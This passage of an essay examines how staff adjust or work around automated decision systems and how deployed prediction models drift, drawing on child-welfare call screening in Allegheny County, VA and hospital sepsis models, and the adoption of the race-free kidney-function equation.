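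*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post from the University of Minnesota research lab GroupLens, describes a worker assessing a report about a family. The worker checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs, and dismissed a prison term from ten years earlier as no longer relevant. The county's risk model uses criminal history as an input whether or not it is relevant to the allegation.

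The worker's reasoning is sensible if the question is whether the parents use drugs now. Someone who thinks the county screens calls to predict harm over the next few years might give the old conviction some weight. Colleagues who handle cases alone can disagree about what a rule is for without ever finding out.

### The latitude to depart from a rule

Staff often have latitude because their instructions are imprecise. Zacka (2018), a political theorist who did eight months of fieldwork in an anti-poverty agency in the north-eastern United States, describes directives that are often vague and conflicting, so front-line staff have to decide what they mean. Staff also make exceptions to clear rules. Alkhatib and Bernstein point out that police officers who ignore drivers slightly above the speed limit have in effect raised it.

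Programmers cannot code a vague directive, so somebody usually has to choose an exact rule when a task is automated. Alkhatib and Bernstein describe this as shifting discretion from the bureaucrat to the engineer. The engineer makes the choice once, before any cases arrive, and will probably have moved to another project by the time it is out of date.

Staff can also see what is wrong with a rule and still have to apply it. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, report on two years of fieldwork at a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest. One supervisor explained that relatives who want to foster a child must have a home that meets every safety code. She thought the rules made sense in principle but made the agency lose many good placements, because relatives could not afford to move or to repair everything.

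### Answering for the departure

An adjustment that nobody else hears about affects only one case. The management scholars Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland explained in 2003 how an adjustment can last. They distinguished the general idea of a routine, such as how a department hires people, from each particular performance of it. No two performances are identical, because the people and circumstances differ. When colleagues see a variation that works and repeat it, the general idea changes. Feldman and Pentland treated written procedures as separate from the routine itself, so a routine can adapt to events while the manual stays the same.

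Courts have a formal version of this process. A litigant can argue that her circumstances are unusual, the judge gives reasons for accepting or rejecting the argument, and later judges can follow those reasons or criticise them. Most offices rely on conversation and perhaps a supervisor's signature. This takes much less work, but only the closest colleagues may learn what was decided.

### Correction before and after a decision

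Alkhatib and Bernstein use Lipsky's work to explain why automated decisions about people often seem absurd. They use the term "street-level algorithm" for any system that makes such decisions directly, such as a content filter or a fraud detector. A person who meets an unusual case can ask what the policy is for and refine her understanding of it before she decides. A trained classifier applies the boundary it learned earlier, perhaps with great confidence. Its developers can correct it only after it has made the decision and somebody has complained or supplied new data.

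A clear example comes from Facebook, where mothers protested in 2008 about the removal of photographs of them breastfeeding. The company changed its policy to allow such pictures. As the photographs came in, its moderators debated whether the exception still applied if the baby was not actually feeding, or if an older child or an adult was at the breast. A nudity detector would remove one of these photographs without that debate if its training led it to classify the picture as nudity.

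More training data would help less than one might expect, because unusual cases often involve rare combinations of features. A dataset ten or a hundred times as large might contain only one more example of a given combination.

Alkhatib and Bernstein acknowledge that officials have often used their discretion to discriminate. They also acknowledge assuming that algorithms need feedback before they can update, and will keep confidently mislabelling new kinds of case. They saw nothing in the machine learning of 2019 to challenge these assumptions, but the assumptions apply less well to a language model that reasons about a case before answering.

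The theory explains drift caused by some context changes better than drift caused by value changes. A context change may produce cases that a thoughtful person would recognise as strange, but when a shop changes its values by raising its refund limit, a refund of 70 euros looks the same as before. Feedback after the decision helps only if the person giving it knows about the new policy.

### Call screening in Allegheny County

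Some of the best field evidence of staff correcting an automated system comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate, or "screen in", a report of possible neglect or abuse. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which shows a risk score from 1 to 20. One model estimates the chance that the authorities will place a child outside the home, and another estimates the chance that somebody will report the child again. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the report. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

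For part of this time the tool often showed the wrong score, because database queries wrongly returned zero for some facts about families. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) report in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that the fault lasted until February 2019 without the screeners knowing. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, and the wrong ones tended to be too low. Screeners could still look up the correct facts in the county's records.

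De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to test whether workers followed the tool blindly. They compared the scores workers saw with corrected scores calculated later. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding cases in which the worker had no choice, such as allegations of sexual abuse.

The workers did pay attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after it arrived, probably because the agency investigates as many as its resources allow, but they chose different ones. They investigated 71% of the cases that the corrected calculation would have labelled mandatory, up from 58% before the tool.

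They also departed from the tool more often when it was wrong:

| Group of referrals | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11–15, corrected score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, all others | About 30% |
| Mandatory label displayed, all cases | 66% |
| Mandatory label displayed by mistake | 57% |

Workers were about as likely to investigate a case that deserved the mandatory label whatever score they saw, even if the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. Later events suggest these were good decisions. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, more than half of the investigations of underestimated cases led the agency to offer services to the family, compared with 15% of other investigations.

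The workers were worse at dealing with scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear effect of overestimation only among the highest displayed scores. In a longer paper with the same title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) used regression analysis and found a slight tendency towards automation bias (following a system despite evidence that it is wrong). The bias appeared where a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case. Even this modest limit on workers' discretion may therefore have let some errors through.

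The study was observational because it would be unethical to show random false scores to people who protect children. Its benchmark was the model's corrected score, which may be a poor guide to a child's safety. The results also don't show that workers noticed anything wrong with the tool. Suppose two cases both display a score of 13, but one should have scored 18 because the tool missed several earlier reports about the family. A screener who opens that file will see the reports and investigate, perhaps without ever wondering why the score was only 13.

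The workers had unusually good conditions for this. They could hear the caller and search the original records, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. They also had time, since a call took 25 to 35 minutes on average, including the report to the supervisor. Many staff who check automated decisions have far less information and only a few seconds.

The error in this study is related to drift but differs from it, because the county's aims stayed the same and the correct facts were in its database the whole time. If the county had decided to send neglect cases caused by poverty to a housing service rather than to investigators, no family's file would have contained that decision, so a screener could not have discovered it by reading more carefully. The study is good evidence that people with independent information can limit the damage from a faulty system, but only indirect evidence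 that they will keep up with changes in what their employer wants.

### Uneven treatment

Discretion makes the outcome depend on who handles the case, so a family could face an investigation because of who answered the telephone. Cheng and Chouldechova compared senior workers, who had screened at least 300 referrals before the tool arrived and 300 afterwards, with colleagues who started later or worked temporarily. The senior workers were far more likely to investigate, even when the displayed score and the other recorded facts were the same.

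De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people who had never done the job without a score would still be able to compensate for bad scores. Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that experience affected this ability, although newer workers' decisions followed the scores more closely in general. This is mildly reassuring, but the newcomers had joined an office that still had experienced staff, and the finding may not hold once those staff retire.

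Staff may also correct some kinds of error more readily than others. Fogliato and colleagues cite research on sentencing in Maryland, where court staff sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges became more lenient when the recommendation for a violent offence was too low, but tended to discount recommendations that were too high. The hotline workers in Allegheny did roughly the opposite and were better at catching scores that understated the risk. Both groups may have mostly corrected the errors that worried them, which for the hotline workers would have been missing a child in danger.

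Exceptions can disadvantage people without anyone intending it. If a teacher waives an entry requirement for every student who asks, women may benefit less because they are less likely to ask, according to research that Alkhatib and Bernstein cite. Lipsky described how overworked staff use discretion to cope, for example by favouring clients who are easy to help. A study that Cheng and Chouldechova describe found that Kentucky judges overrode lenient bail recommendations more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants.

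Research on race in child welfare is more favourable to the staff, though the result depends on the comparison. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, found that the Allegheny tool alone would have produced larger racial disparities than workers using it did. Fogliato and colleagues agreed, but found that disparities were about the same as before the tool was introduced. However, Rittenhouse and colleagues, in a paper accepted in May 2026, found that the tool had narrowed the gap between Black and white children in both investigations and removals from home. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment, also found that access to a risk score reduced racial disproportion in investigations of low-risk children.

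The workers seem to have restrained the tool, which may also have restrained them. An office that relied entirely on its workers' discretion would lose the tool's check on them.

### Practical drift and the normalisation of deviance

A local adjustment can be dangerous if other people still rely on the written rule. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Scott Snook analysed the accident in *Friendly Fire* (2000). The operation's orders required fighters to check the no-fly zone before any other aircraft entered. Helicopter crews, whose missions did not suit that timetable, had got used to flying in earlier. The fighter pilots believed no friendly aircraft could be there.

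Snook used the term practical drift for the gradual separation of local practice from written procedure. Each unit's adjustment makes sense to its own members, and nothing goes wrong while the units work separately. The drift becomes dangerous when the units suddenly depend on one another and each assumes that the others are following the written rules. Practical drift, unlike specification drift, is a change in behaviour. But the helicopter crews, much like the cashier, adapted a rule that did not suit their work, and the people who most needed to know never learned of the change.

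Reporting a departure is not always enough either. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Under the design, hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. When some seals came back damaged from early flights, engineers analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and the flights continued. Each safe return made a little more damage seem normal, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance.

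In Vaughan's account, the people involved mostly followed procedure. They documented the damage and passed their assessments up through formal reviews, where the reviewers had come to see the damage the same way. Abandoning a sound standard can feel much like updating an old one to the people doing it. The cashier can point to a decision to raise the refund limit, whereas the engineers could point mainly to flights and tests that had turned out well.

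### Adjustments that managers cannot see

In Allegheny County, screeners compensated for wrong scores for more than two years without knowing there was a fault to report. According to Saxena and Guha, *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) found through interviews that the county had told screeners very little about how the tool worked, and that the screeners played a game together to learn more about it. Staff who have to guess how a system normally behaves can't easily recognise a malfunction, and managers have less reason to look for one when staff are good at working around bad scores.

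Staff at the Midwestern agency hid their adjustments on purpose. Caseworkers there fill in a 104-item assessment of each foster child's needs and strengths. Its designers meant it to help people discuss a child's care, but an algorithm now uses the answers to recommend mental health services and a level of foster home, and to set foster parents' payments. The assessment may have been unsuited to this use from the start, so this is not a clear case of drift, but the case shows what staff may do when they cannot override a system openly.

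Staff change the assessment data instead of the rules. One child became severely ill around the holidays every year, and a foster parent had to give up work to care for the child full-time. The assessment covers only the previous 30 days, so staff raised the scores in advance. This seems an entirely reasonable reading of what the payments are for. Staff also exaggerated children's needs because they thought the basic rate was too low and feared that a good placement would collapse. Others exaggerated under pressure from foster parents, some of whom expected the same $1,500 they had received for a previous child. When residential centres were full, staff altered the scores so that a child could go to a group home or foster home that was not equipped to help.

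Experienced caseworkers taught new ones how to alter the scores without attracting attention. The practice spread among colleagues, as Feldman and Pentland would expect, but the people who could have changed the algorithm saw only the altered scores. Saxena and Guha found that the data no longer reflected the children's mental health needs and that some children were sent to services they did not need. If officials compared the scores with the payments, the two would match, so the comparison would not show that the basic rate was too low. A model trained on these records would learn from the altered scores as if they described the children accurately.

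The same agency also had a tool that made disagreement visible. Staff met to discuss each case, scored seven aspects of the child's situation and kept their notes with the scores. If a score fell over time, supervisors arranged a consultation and agreed on what to do next. Most of the staff Saxena and Guha interviewed liked the tool, although their opinion doesn't show that it helped the children. It also required a lot of training and many hours of meetings, at an agency where most case managers leave within two years.

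## Measurements of prediction models after deployment

To measure how a deployed system's performance changes over time, researchers need records of its predictions and the actual outcomes. Hospitals keep both, so most long-run measurements come from medicine. These measurements are of performance drift, which often accompanies specification drift because an organisation may no longer want a model that predicts badly after its surroundings have changed.

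### A risk score for five million veterans

The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) calculates a weekly risk score for more than five million veterans in its primary care. A formula estimates each veteran's chance of going into hospital or dying within 90 days, and the VA converts the estimates into a ranking from 0 to 99. Developers fitted the formula to records from 2016, and the VA deployed it in January 2019.

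Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, used the original formula to recalculate the scores for each December from 2016 to 2020. They checked what happened to each veteran by the following March. Their data contain 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million people. Like several VA offices, they treated a score of 90 or more as high risk.

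| Date of score | All veterans who went into hospital or died | High-risk veterans who did | Share of all cases that the score caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 3.8% | 18.3% | 48% |
| December 2017 | 3.9% | 18.7% | 48% |
| December 2018 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 47% |
| December 2019 | 3.1% | 15.7% | 50% |
| December 2020 | 3.0% | 14.3% | 48% |

By the last year, a high-risk label was noticeably less likely to be right. Kolla and colleagues estimate that the change produced 18,288 extra false alarms. Overall accuracy and the AUROC stayed stable. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome scores higher than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

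Most of the decline occurred because hospital stays and deaths became about a fifth rarer. The score is a ranking, so the VA labels about a tenth of veterans high-risk every year, however healthy they are as a group. With fewer of these events, fewer of the labels could be right. Even if the formula had caught the same share of cases in the last year as in the first, the share of correct labels would have fallen from 18.3% to about 14.5%. Kolla and colleagues also found large shifts in 19 inputs, including office visits and telehealth use, but refitting the formula without those inputs did not reduce the drift.

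The paper associates the decline mainly with the Covid-19 pandemic, because it found no significant drift between the 2016 and 2018 scores but some between the 2019 and 2020 scores. However, the largest fall came between 2018 and 2019, which neither comparison covers. The follow-up for the December 2019 scores ended in March 2020, when Covid-19 had just begun to disrupt American hospitals. Something else probably caused much of that fall, perhaps a change in how the VA recorded hospital stays.

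A manager could easily have missed all this. Some VA offices track the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit, which was 2.9% for the 2018 scores and 2.8% for the 2020 scores. Over the same period, the share of false alarms among high-risk veterans who received a visit rose from 61% to 69%.

### Four systems in one healthcare organisation

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. One predicted transfers to intensive care, and another predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A third supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and the fourth predicted bad outcomes from medical scans. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during the study.

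Kopanitsa measured AUROC and calibration. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means that the model tends to exaggerate the differences in risk between patients.

| System | AUROC before launch | AUROC, first 6 months | AUROC, later | Slope before launch | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care transfer | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
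| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Outcomes from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Calibration usually worsened first. The sepsis system's AUROC barely changed in the first six months, although its risk estimates were already less reliable. When staff act on a threshold, poor calibration means the wrong number of patients will cross it, even if the model still ranks them well.

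The decline had little connection with changes in patient demographics. Calibration was worse when more inputs were missing at the time of prediction or arrived late. In the two acute-care systems, the missing inputs were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. A context change like this can occur without any change in the patients. If nurses start entering blood pressure readings at the end of a shift, for instance, a model may base an afternoon prediction on the morning's readings.

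The organisation could see missing inputs immediately, but confirming whether predictions were right took 3 to 14 days for sepsis and 2 to 8 weeks for the outpatient diagnoses.

Kopanitsa presents the link with missing data as an association, and data from four anonymous systems in one organisation can't establish much more. Some of the decline may not be drift. The average slope was already 0.08 lower in the first three months than before launch, so the tests before launch may have overstated the models' performance.

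### Six models at two German hospitals

Models do not always get worse over time. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at each of two German hospitals, using records up to 2017 or 2018. They tested the six models on later records, up to 2021, and found no significant change in AUROC from year to year for any of them.

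Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium at one hospital and slightly for sepsis at the other. It did not shift for kidney injury at either hospital. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suspect this is because they identified kidney injury from laboratory values, but sepsis and delirium from discharge codes, which depend on hospitals' coding habits. When they weighed correct alerts against false ones, they found no significant loss of usefulness.

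At the community hospital, the share of patients who would have triggered a sepsis alert if the models had been live rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although about 1.7% of patients had sepsis in both years. The rise began before the pandemic, probably because patients' records contained more observations each year. At the other hospital, which specialises in heart disease and diabetes, records also grew longer but the sepsis alert rate stayed at about 13%.

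This is useful evidence that models can keep ranking patients well for several years, including the first two years of the pandemic. It is weaker evidence about live systems, because nobody received or acted on the alerts. Several members of the team also worked for Dedalus HealthCare, a software company, and were testing their own models.

### The Epic Sepsis Model in the spring of 2020

Many American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores a patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. The University of Michigan's hospital sent its staff an alert when a patient scored 6 or more. The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient.

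Nurses were the first to notice the problem. They reported far more alerts than they could cope with, and the hospital's committee for clinical AI responded. The committee's head, Karandeep Singh, said these reports were also the main reason he and his colleagues later counted the alerts, according to Piatek's article from the university's medical centre, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

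*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, November 2021) compared patient numbers and daily sepsis alerts from three weeks before and three weeks after the first Covid-19 case in each of four health systems, including Michigan's. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, as hospitals cancelled planned operations. Yet alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, and reached 1,504 a day two weeks later.

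The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The cancelled operations explain part of the rise, because they removed relatively healthy people from the wards. But even if none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, the share would have risen only to 14%. The remaining patients must have been sicker, or at least the model must have rated them as sicker.

It is unclear how many of the extra alerts were wrong. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call them spurious and explain that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues, whose paper shares an author (Singh) with that one, did not test the model's accuracy, but note that even correct alerts can be disruptive when staff are overstretched. Whether the alerts were wrong or just disruptive, a threshold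 that the hospital had accepted stopped being acceptable after a change with a known date, so the case meets the test for specification drift.

The model also had a weakness that the pandemic did not cause. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues examined 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital between October 2018 and December 2020. When they counted every prediction up to discharge, the AUROC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded predictions made after staff had begun to test for sepsis or treat it, the AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

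Much of the model's apparent skill may therefore have come from signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis. Most of those stays were before the pandemic, so the model had probably never given much early warning, and only the surge in alerts is evidence of drift.

Nurses could detect this surge because it was sudden and interrupted their work. Staff may be much worse at detecting a slow decline. As calibration deteriorated in Kopanitsa's two acute-care systems, the rate at which staff acknowledged or overrode alerts had no clear relationship with it. When a system acts without alerting anyone, there may be nobody to complain as the nurses did.

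### Earlier evidence from simulated deployments

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, reported that models got worse with age in 91% of the cases they tested. They paired 32 datasets with four standard types of model. For each of the 128 combinations, they trained the model on a year of data, tested it on data from a later date, and divided the later error by the error at the time of training. They repeated this for thousands of randomly chosen dates.

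The study used datasets without abrupt changes to test whether models would still become less accurate over time. Some declined slowly, while others worked well for a long time and then failed quickly. On one dataset, a neural network began to deteriorate after a year, but a linear regression remained accurate. The rate of decline therefore depends on the type of model as well as on changes in its surroundings.

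The 91% figure is weak evidence of how often live systems fail. It includes mild declines as well as severe ones, and the 32 datasets come from only four fields. They cover flight delays at 15 airports, the prices of 11 shares, waiting times at four clinics of one hospital, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. Share prices are also unusually hard for some models to predict. A random forest, for example, cannot predict a price higher than any in its training data.

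Vela and colleagues refitted the models offline and nobody relied on the predictions, so the results may not show how a live system would perform. A live system might do better because its owners recalibrate it or switch it off. It might also do worse because live data arrive late or with gaps, and the study excluded datasets with missing values.

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar offline test with intensive care records from a Boston hospital. The researchers trained models on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on patients from 2017 to 2019. The sepsis model's AUROC fell by 0.090, which meant roughly one more missed case for every 11 patients with sepsis. The performance of models that predicted death or the need for a ventilator changed much less. An organisation therefore can't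 apply one expiry date to all its models, even when they use the same records.

### Useful predictions that look wrong

Useful predictions from a live system change the outcomes used to measure its accuracy, a problem that offline tests avoid. If a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of septic shock, and their doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk, about 20 patients go into shock instead of 40. The model then appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes such a model as a victim of its own success. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* points out that the model looks less accurate the more effective the treatment is.

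Treatment can also worsen the model's ranking of patients. If it reduced those patients' risk to 10%, the same as everyone else's on the ward, the model's scores would no longer separate patients who go into shock from those who don't. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* concludes that a worse ranking after deployment may indicate a benefit. It also warns that a model can stay accurate while its use does harm. For example, doctors might withhold treatment from patients with a poor predicted chance of survival, and some of them might then die because of the prediction.

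All four of Kopanitsa's systems came to overestimate risk on average, possibly in part because staff acted on the warnings and prevented some of the outcomes. Kopanitsa acknowledges this possibility but did not model it. The outpatient diagnosis system provides a partial check, because a prediction cannot prevent a disease that the patient already has. Its calibration also declined, but less than that of the two acute-care systems, so successful treatment may account for part of the decline in those two.

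The VA's results are harder to explain this way. Hospital stays and deaths fell by about a fifth in both the high-risk group and everyone else. If extra help for high-risk veterans had prevented many hospital stays, the fall should have been concentrated among those veterans.

The problem is not easy to remove. A hospital could check the model only on untreated patients, but *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) explains that these patients tend to have low predicted risk. Clinicians' trust in the model also changes over time, which alters who gets treated, so this method may show a decline in the model's performance that has not occurred. The hospital could instead withhold predictions for randomly chosen patients. That would allow a fair comparison, but it might deny those patients a warning that has become part of normal care. *Designing monitoring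 strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) recommends defining the monitoring target in causal terms, since this determines whether ordinary records are enough or the hospital needs an experiment.

### Accuracy against the original target

An organisation could measure accuracy perfectly and still not know whether to revise its specification. Kolla and colleagues suggest that the right measure depends on how an organisation uses a score. If a score helps to decide who needs palliative care, they would track the share of at-risk patients it identifies, which stayed at about 48% for the VA. If a score predicts hospital stays and leads to interventions, they would track false alarms, which became more common. The same formula could therefore remain acceptable to one VA office and become unacceptable to another.

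These studies can show that a context change, such as late data entry or a pandemic, has made a model worse at its original task. But as in the fraud example, they miss a value change, because researchers score the predictions against the original target. The same applies to studies of how accurately criminal-justice risk scores predict reoffending.

Suppose the VA had decided in 2019 to give less weight to hospital stays and more to whether veterans could continue to live at home. A planned operation that let a veteran climb the stairs again would be a good outcome under the new policy, but the formula would still count it as a bad one. To discover that the target was out of date, someone would have to ask the VA's managers which outcomes they now wanted to prevent.

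## The kidney-function formula: a documented change of values

After the American task force recommended a kidney-function formula that omits race, surveys counted the laboratories that had adopted it. The counts are one measure of how far a specification can lag behind its profession, although people still dispute whether the profession changed its values or its reading of the evidence.

### What the formula estimates

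The glomerular filtration rate is the volume of blood plasma that the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly requires an infusion and timed collections of blood and urine, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that comes mostly from muscle. Creatinine builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, but a muscular person also has more of it. Laboratory software calculates the estimate (eGFR) automatically. The National Kidney Foundation supplies a sample request for laboratories' IT staff that sets out the formula as a series of IF statements.

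Doctors act on the result at several thresholds, measured in millilitres per minute and adjusted for body size. An estimate that stays below 60 for three months is enough to diagnose chronic kidney disease. International guidelines recommend referral to a specialist below 30, and a patient can join the waiting list for a transplant at 20. Oliver, Nee and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Race-Free Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimations on CKD Prevalence*, note that the estimate also affects the dosing of drugs such as metformin and that a low one can rule a person out as a kidney donor. Errors in either direction can therefore do harm.

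*Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) traces the race adjustment to an equation published in 1999. In the study behind it, Black participants had a higher measured filtration rate than other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex, so the developers multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.21. An improved equation in 2009 reduced the multiplier to 1.159. Its developers treated race partly as a stand-in for muscle mass, but Mohottige and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that muscle mass differs by race. They also point out that staff in the first study assigned race by skin colour.

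### One patient under two equations

For a man whose creatinine $c$ is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 equation is

$$\text{eGFR}=141\left(\frac{c}{0.9}\right)^{-1.209}\times 0.993^{\,\text{age}}\;\;[\times\,1.159\text{ if Black}]$$

and the 2021 equation is

$$\text{eGFR}=142\left(\frac{c}{0.9}\right)^{-1.200}\times 0.9938^{\,\text{age}}$$

For a Black man of 50 with a creatinine of 1.5, the 2009 equation gives about 54 before the multiplier and 62 after it, while the 2021 equation gives 56. *National Kidney Foundation Laboratory Engagement Working Group Recommendations* (Miller, Kaufman and colleagues, 2022) lists the same results. The change of equation alone puts him below 60, and if his results stay there for three months, he has chronic kidney disease.

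| Patient | 2009 equation | 2009 equation, multiplier deleted | 2021 equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black man, 50, creatinine 1.5 | 62 | 54 | 56 |
| Non-Black man, 50, creatinine 1.5 | 54 | 54 | 56 |
| Non-Black man, 70, creatinine 1.25 | 58 | 58 | 62 |

Some laboratories had already deleted the multiplier on their own, which lowers the estimate for Black patients and leaves everyone else's unchanged. The 2021 equation is instead a new formula, fitted without race to the data behind the 2009 one. It changes the estimates for both groups, so the estimate for the 70-year-old in the table rises above the threshold and he may lose his diagnosis.

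### The dates of the change

The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology formed their task force in July 2020. It considered 26 ways of estimating kidney function, narrowed them to five, and recommended the new equation on 23 September 2021.

Some organisations acted quickly. List, Palevsky and colleagues (2023) report in *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* that the Veterans Health Administration's hospital in Pittsburgh switched within 30 days of the equation's publication, and that the VA required all its laboratories to switch by 1 April 2022. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for American transplant centres, banned race-based estimates in July 2022. Cleveland Clinic Laboratories' *Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate (eGFR) Updates* announced a switch for 26 February 2022, and UF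 Health Pathology Laboratories (2022), in Florida, chose 1 March.

At the other extreme, NorDx, a laboratory company in Maine, adopted the 2021 equation on 24 June 2025, 45 months after the recommendation, but it had already removed race from the older equation it was using. A laboratory that has not adopted the 2021 equation may therefore have already stopped adjusting for race, and the adoption surveys may make the lag look worse than it was.

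### How many laboratories, and how many tests

*Replacing the faulty formula that led to inequity in kidney care* (Robeznieks) describes a March 2022 survey by the College of American Pathologists, which runs quality checks for laboratories. The College contacted 6,317 laboratories and 68% replied. Of those, 76.9% knew about the new equations but only 30.3% had adopted them. A year later, adoption had reached 65.8%.

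The share of tests using the 2021 equation rose faster than the share of laboratories that had adopted it. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* (Williams, 2023) cites figures from Epic Cosmos, a database of patient records from hospitals that use Epic's software. By late October 2022, 70% of recent laboratory reports there used the 2021 equation. In the survey five months later, about two-thirds of laboratories said they had adopted it.

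The two measures differ because a few large laboratories do much of the testing. Labcorp switched in February 2022 and Quest Diagnostics in July, and together they account for over 40% of American test volume. In a region with nine laboratories that each run 100 tests a week and one that runs 2,100, a switch by the largest alone would put adoption at 10% by laboratory and 70% by test. The share of tests is a better guide to how many patients get an up-to-date result, and the share of laboratories to how many organisations still have to switch. The share of laboratories was probably lower than the surveys suggest, because small laboratories were slower to switch and under-represented in the 2022 replies.

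No newer national count seems to exist. The National Kidney Foundation of Michigan's *A Vision for Laboratory Testing for Chronic Kidney Disease in Michigan* (2026) still quotes the 2023 count. It also reports a survey that began in January 2025, in which 5 of 38 Michigan laboratories (about 13%) had not switched. Only 42 of the 103 hospitals approached had replied, and those that did not reply may well be slower to switch. In April 2026 the National Kidney Foundation of Michigan (2026) was still offering laboratories a template letter, with a blank for the date, to tell doctors about the switch.

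### What slowed the switch

The new formula needs one fewer input than the old one and uses a few different constants, so programming it is a small job. According to Charles and colleagues, the standard codes that computers use to label the results were also ready within days, although they normally take at least six months.

Most of the work of switching equations was outside the formula itself. Jonathan Genzen, who led the 2022 survey, said in *CAP Survey Sees Labs Aware of New Kidney Function Equations* (Bonislawski, 2022) that laboratories had to validate the equation and build it into their own software and patients' electronic records. Large laboratories had to give their customers time to do the same. Many hospitals also required approval from a medical board. Miller and colleagues add that the software must not plot new results on the same trend line as old ones, since a patient could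 seem to get worse overnight. Pharmacists, dietitians, transplant teams and researchers needed warning too. The task force had said to adopt the equation "immediately", which Miller and colleagues interpreted as promptly, within each laboratory's capabilities.

This was fast for the field. In a 2019 survey of laboratories that reported creatinine-based estimates, only 34% used the equation published in 2009, and 43% used a version from 2006. The remaining 23% used equations that did not suit modern, standardised creatinine tests. Those laboratories also had a context change to deal with, because the blood test had improved while their formula had stayed the same.

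The 2009 equation improved accuracy but took a decade to reach a third of laboratories, while the 2021 equation, which removed race, reached two-thirds in 18 months. The 2021 equation also had a coordinated campaign behind it and, in the VA, a mandate, so the comparison doesn't prove that value changes spread faster than technical improvements. It does suggest that ordinary technical updates may take much longer to spread than the 2021 equation did.

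Changing the laboratory's formula also did not change every decision based on kidney function. Many pharmacists adjust doses with a separate equation from 1976, based on 249 hospitalised Canadian men. Healio's *National Kidney Foundation consensus* (2025) reports that a National Kidney Foundation group published a consensus in November 2024 urging them to move to race-free eGFR. A hospital could therefore have updated its laboratory's formula in 2022 and still be using the 1976 equation to choose doses for the same patients.

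### Who gained and who lost a diagnosis

Oliver and colleagues applied both equations to stored results from 1.5 million adults in the US Military Health System. Under the 2021 equation, the number of Black adults classified as having stage 3 to 5 kidney disease rose by 58%, from 4,147 to 6,556. The number of other adults classified this way fell by 30%, from 27,596 to 19,213, so the overall total fell.

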